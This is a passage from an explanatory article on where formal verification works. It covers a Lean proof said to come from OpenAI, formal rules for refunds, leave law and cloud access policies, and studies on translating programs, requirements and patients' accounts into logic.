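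OpenAI's Lean files contain 327,902 lines, but people checking the translation only need to read the final theorem and the definitions it uses. The theorem is short and uses standard terms from the library. A strange definition that appears only inside the proof can't make Lean accept a false conclusion, because Lean checks every step from that definition to the final theorem.

According to GeekRadar, the Lean theorem also does not cover other results in OpenAI's six papers, including that there are infinitely many exotic four-dimensional spheres. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, adds that the Lean proof uses a different method from the lead paper. Morrison, who helped develop the lead paper's method, has published a plan for writing a Lean proof that uses it.

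### Everyday subjects that suit formal rules

Few everyday subjects have definitions as exact as those of mathematics. The closest are those where an organisation writes its own rules, such as refund policies, price lists and eligibility for benefits. The organisation can settle an ambiguity by rewriting the rule, as the museum could if its rule about cards were unclear. Nobody can make an unclear medical symptom precise just by deciding what it means.

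Byron Cook, an Amazon vice-president and co-author of the paper on Automated Reasoning checks, makes a similar distinction in *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic* (2025). He recommends formal rules for tax law, personnel policies and the correct use of software libraries, but doubts that anyone could write axioms for what makes a poem good or prove that a furnace won't break down. Another of his examples is eligibility under the US law on family and medical leave. A program can apply that law's limits on working hours and length of service, but the law also refers to a "serious health condition", and a person has to judge whether an illness qualifies before the rules can determine eligibility.

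Even exact rules can be hard to understand. Cloud computing companies control who can open which files with formal policies, written in a language that a computer can process. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) tested how well people could review changes to such policies. On the hardest part of the task, people's accuracy was 39%, and it rose to 93% when they used a tool that calculates which requests a policy allows and summarises them in readable form. People checking a formalisation therefore need good translations from logic into ordinary language too. Amazon's service produces these from fixed templates, so that a language model can't introduce errors into the explanation.

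Software is also a promising area, because a program's behaviour is precise even if the developer's wishes aren't. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a method in which language models translate a program, its environment and the developer's intentions into a formal language. According to the paper, a successful proof doesn't fully verify the original program, because nobody has proved all the translations correct. Developers can review the translations and run tests to find mistakes.

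Laws and technical requirements are often harder to translate than they look. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that turns written requirements into formulas about the order of events, such as "the car must stop before it crosses the line". The system scored 96.4% and 100% on two strict test sets. But its developers had first removed 48% of the original benchmark data because it was ambiguous or inconsistent, and a real user can't discard rules for those reasons. When they tried driving laws, the main obstacle was vocabulary. For example, a program with no symbol for an emergency vehicle can't express a rule about giving way to one.

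Some rules lose their meaning when a programmer makes them exact. *interwhen* (2026), a paper on checking language models as they work, gives the examples "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction". A programmer could replace the first with "respond within ten minutes", which a computer can check. But an employee who waits nine minutes for no reason would pass, and one who takes eleven because of an emergency would fail.

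Personal accounts are harder still. In *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification*, Galitsky (2026) used a language model to translate answers and background knowledge into logic programs, and used these to detect hallucinations. Galitsky scored each method by combining the share of hallucinations it caught with the share of its alarms that were right, where 1 is perfect. On three sets of questions where Galitsky had inserted contradictions, the best scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.85. On patients' descriptions of their own symptoms, every method scored between 0.32 and 0.39, and the most elaborate version did worse than a plain logic program.

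Galitsky blames vague language and symptoms that patients imply but don't state. A patient may write "I haven't been myself since the holidays", which could describe an infection, depression or nothing in particular. A hospital can still use formal rules for drug interactions, because a doctor has already examined the patient and entered a diagnosis and a list of medicines. The doctor has done the hardest part of the formalisation, and the system's answer depends on whether they got it right.
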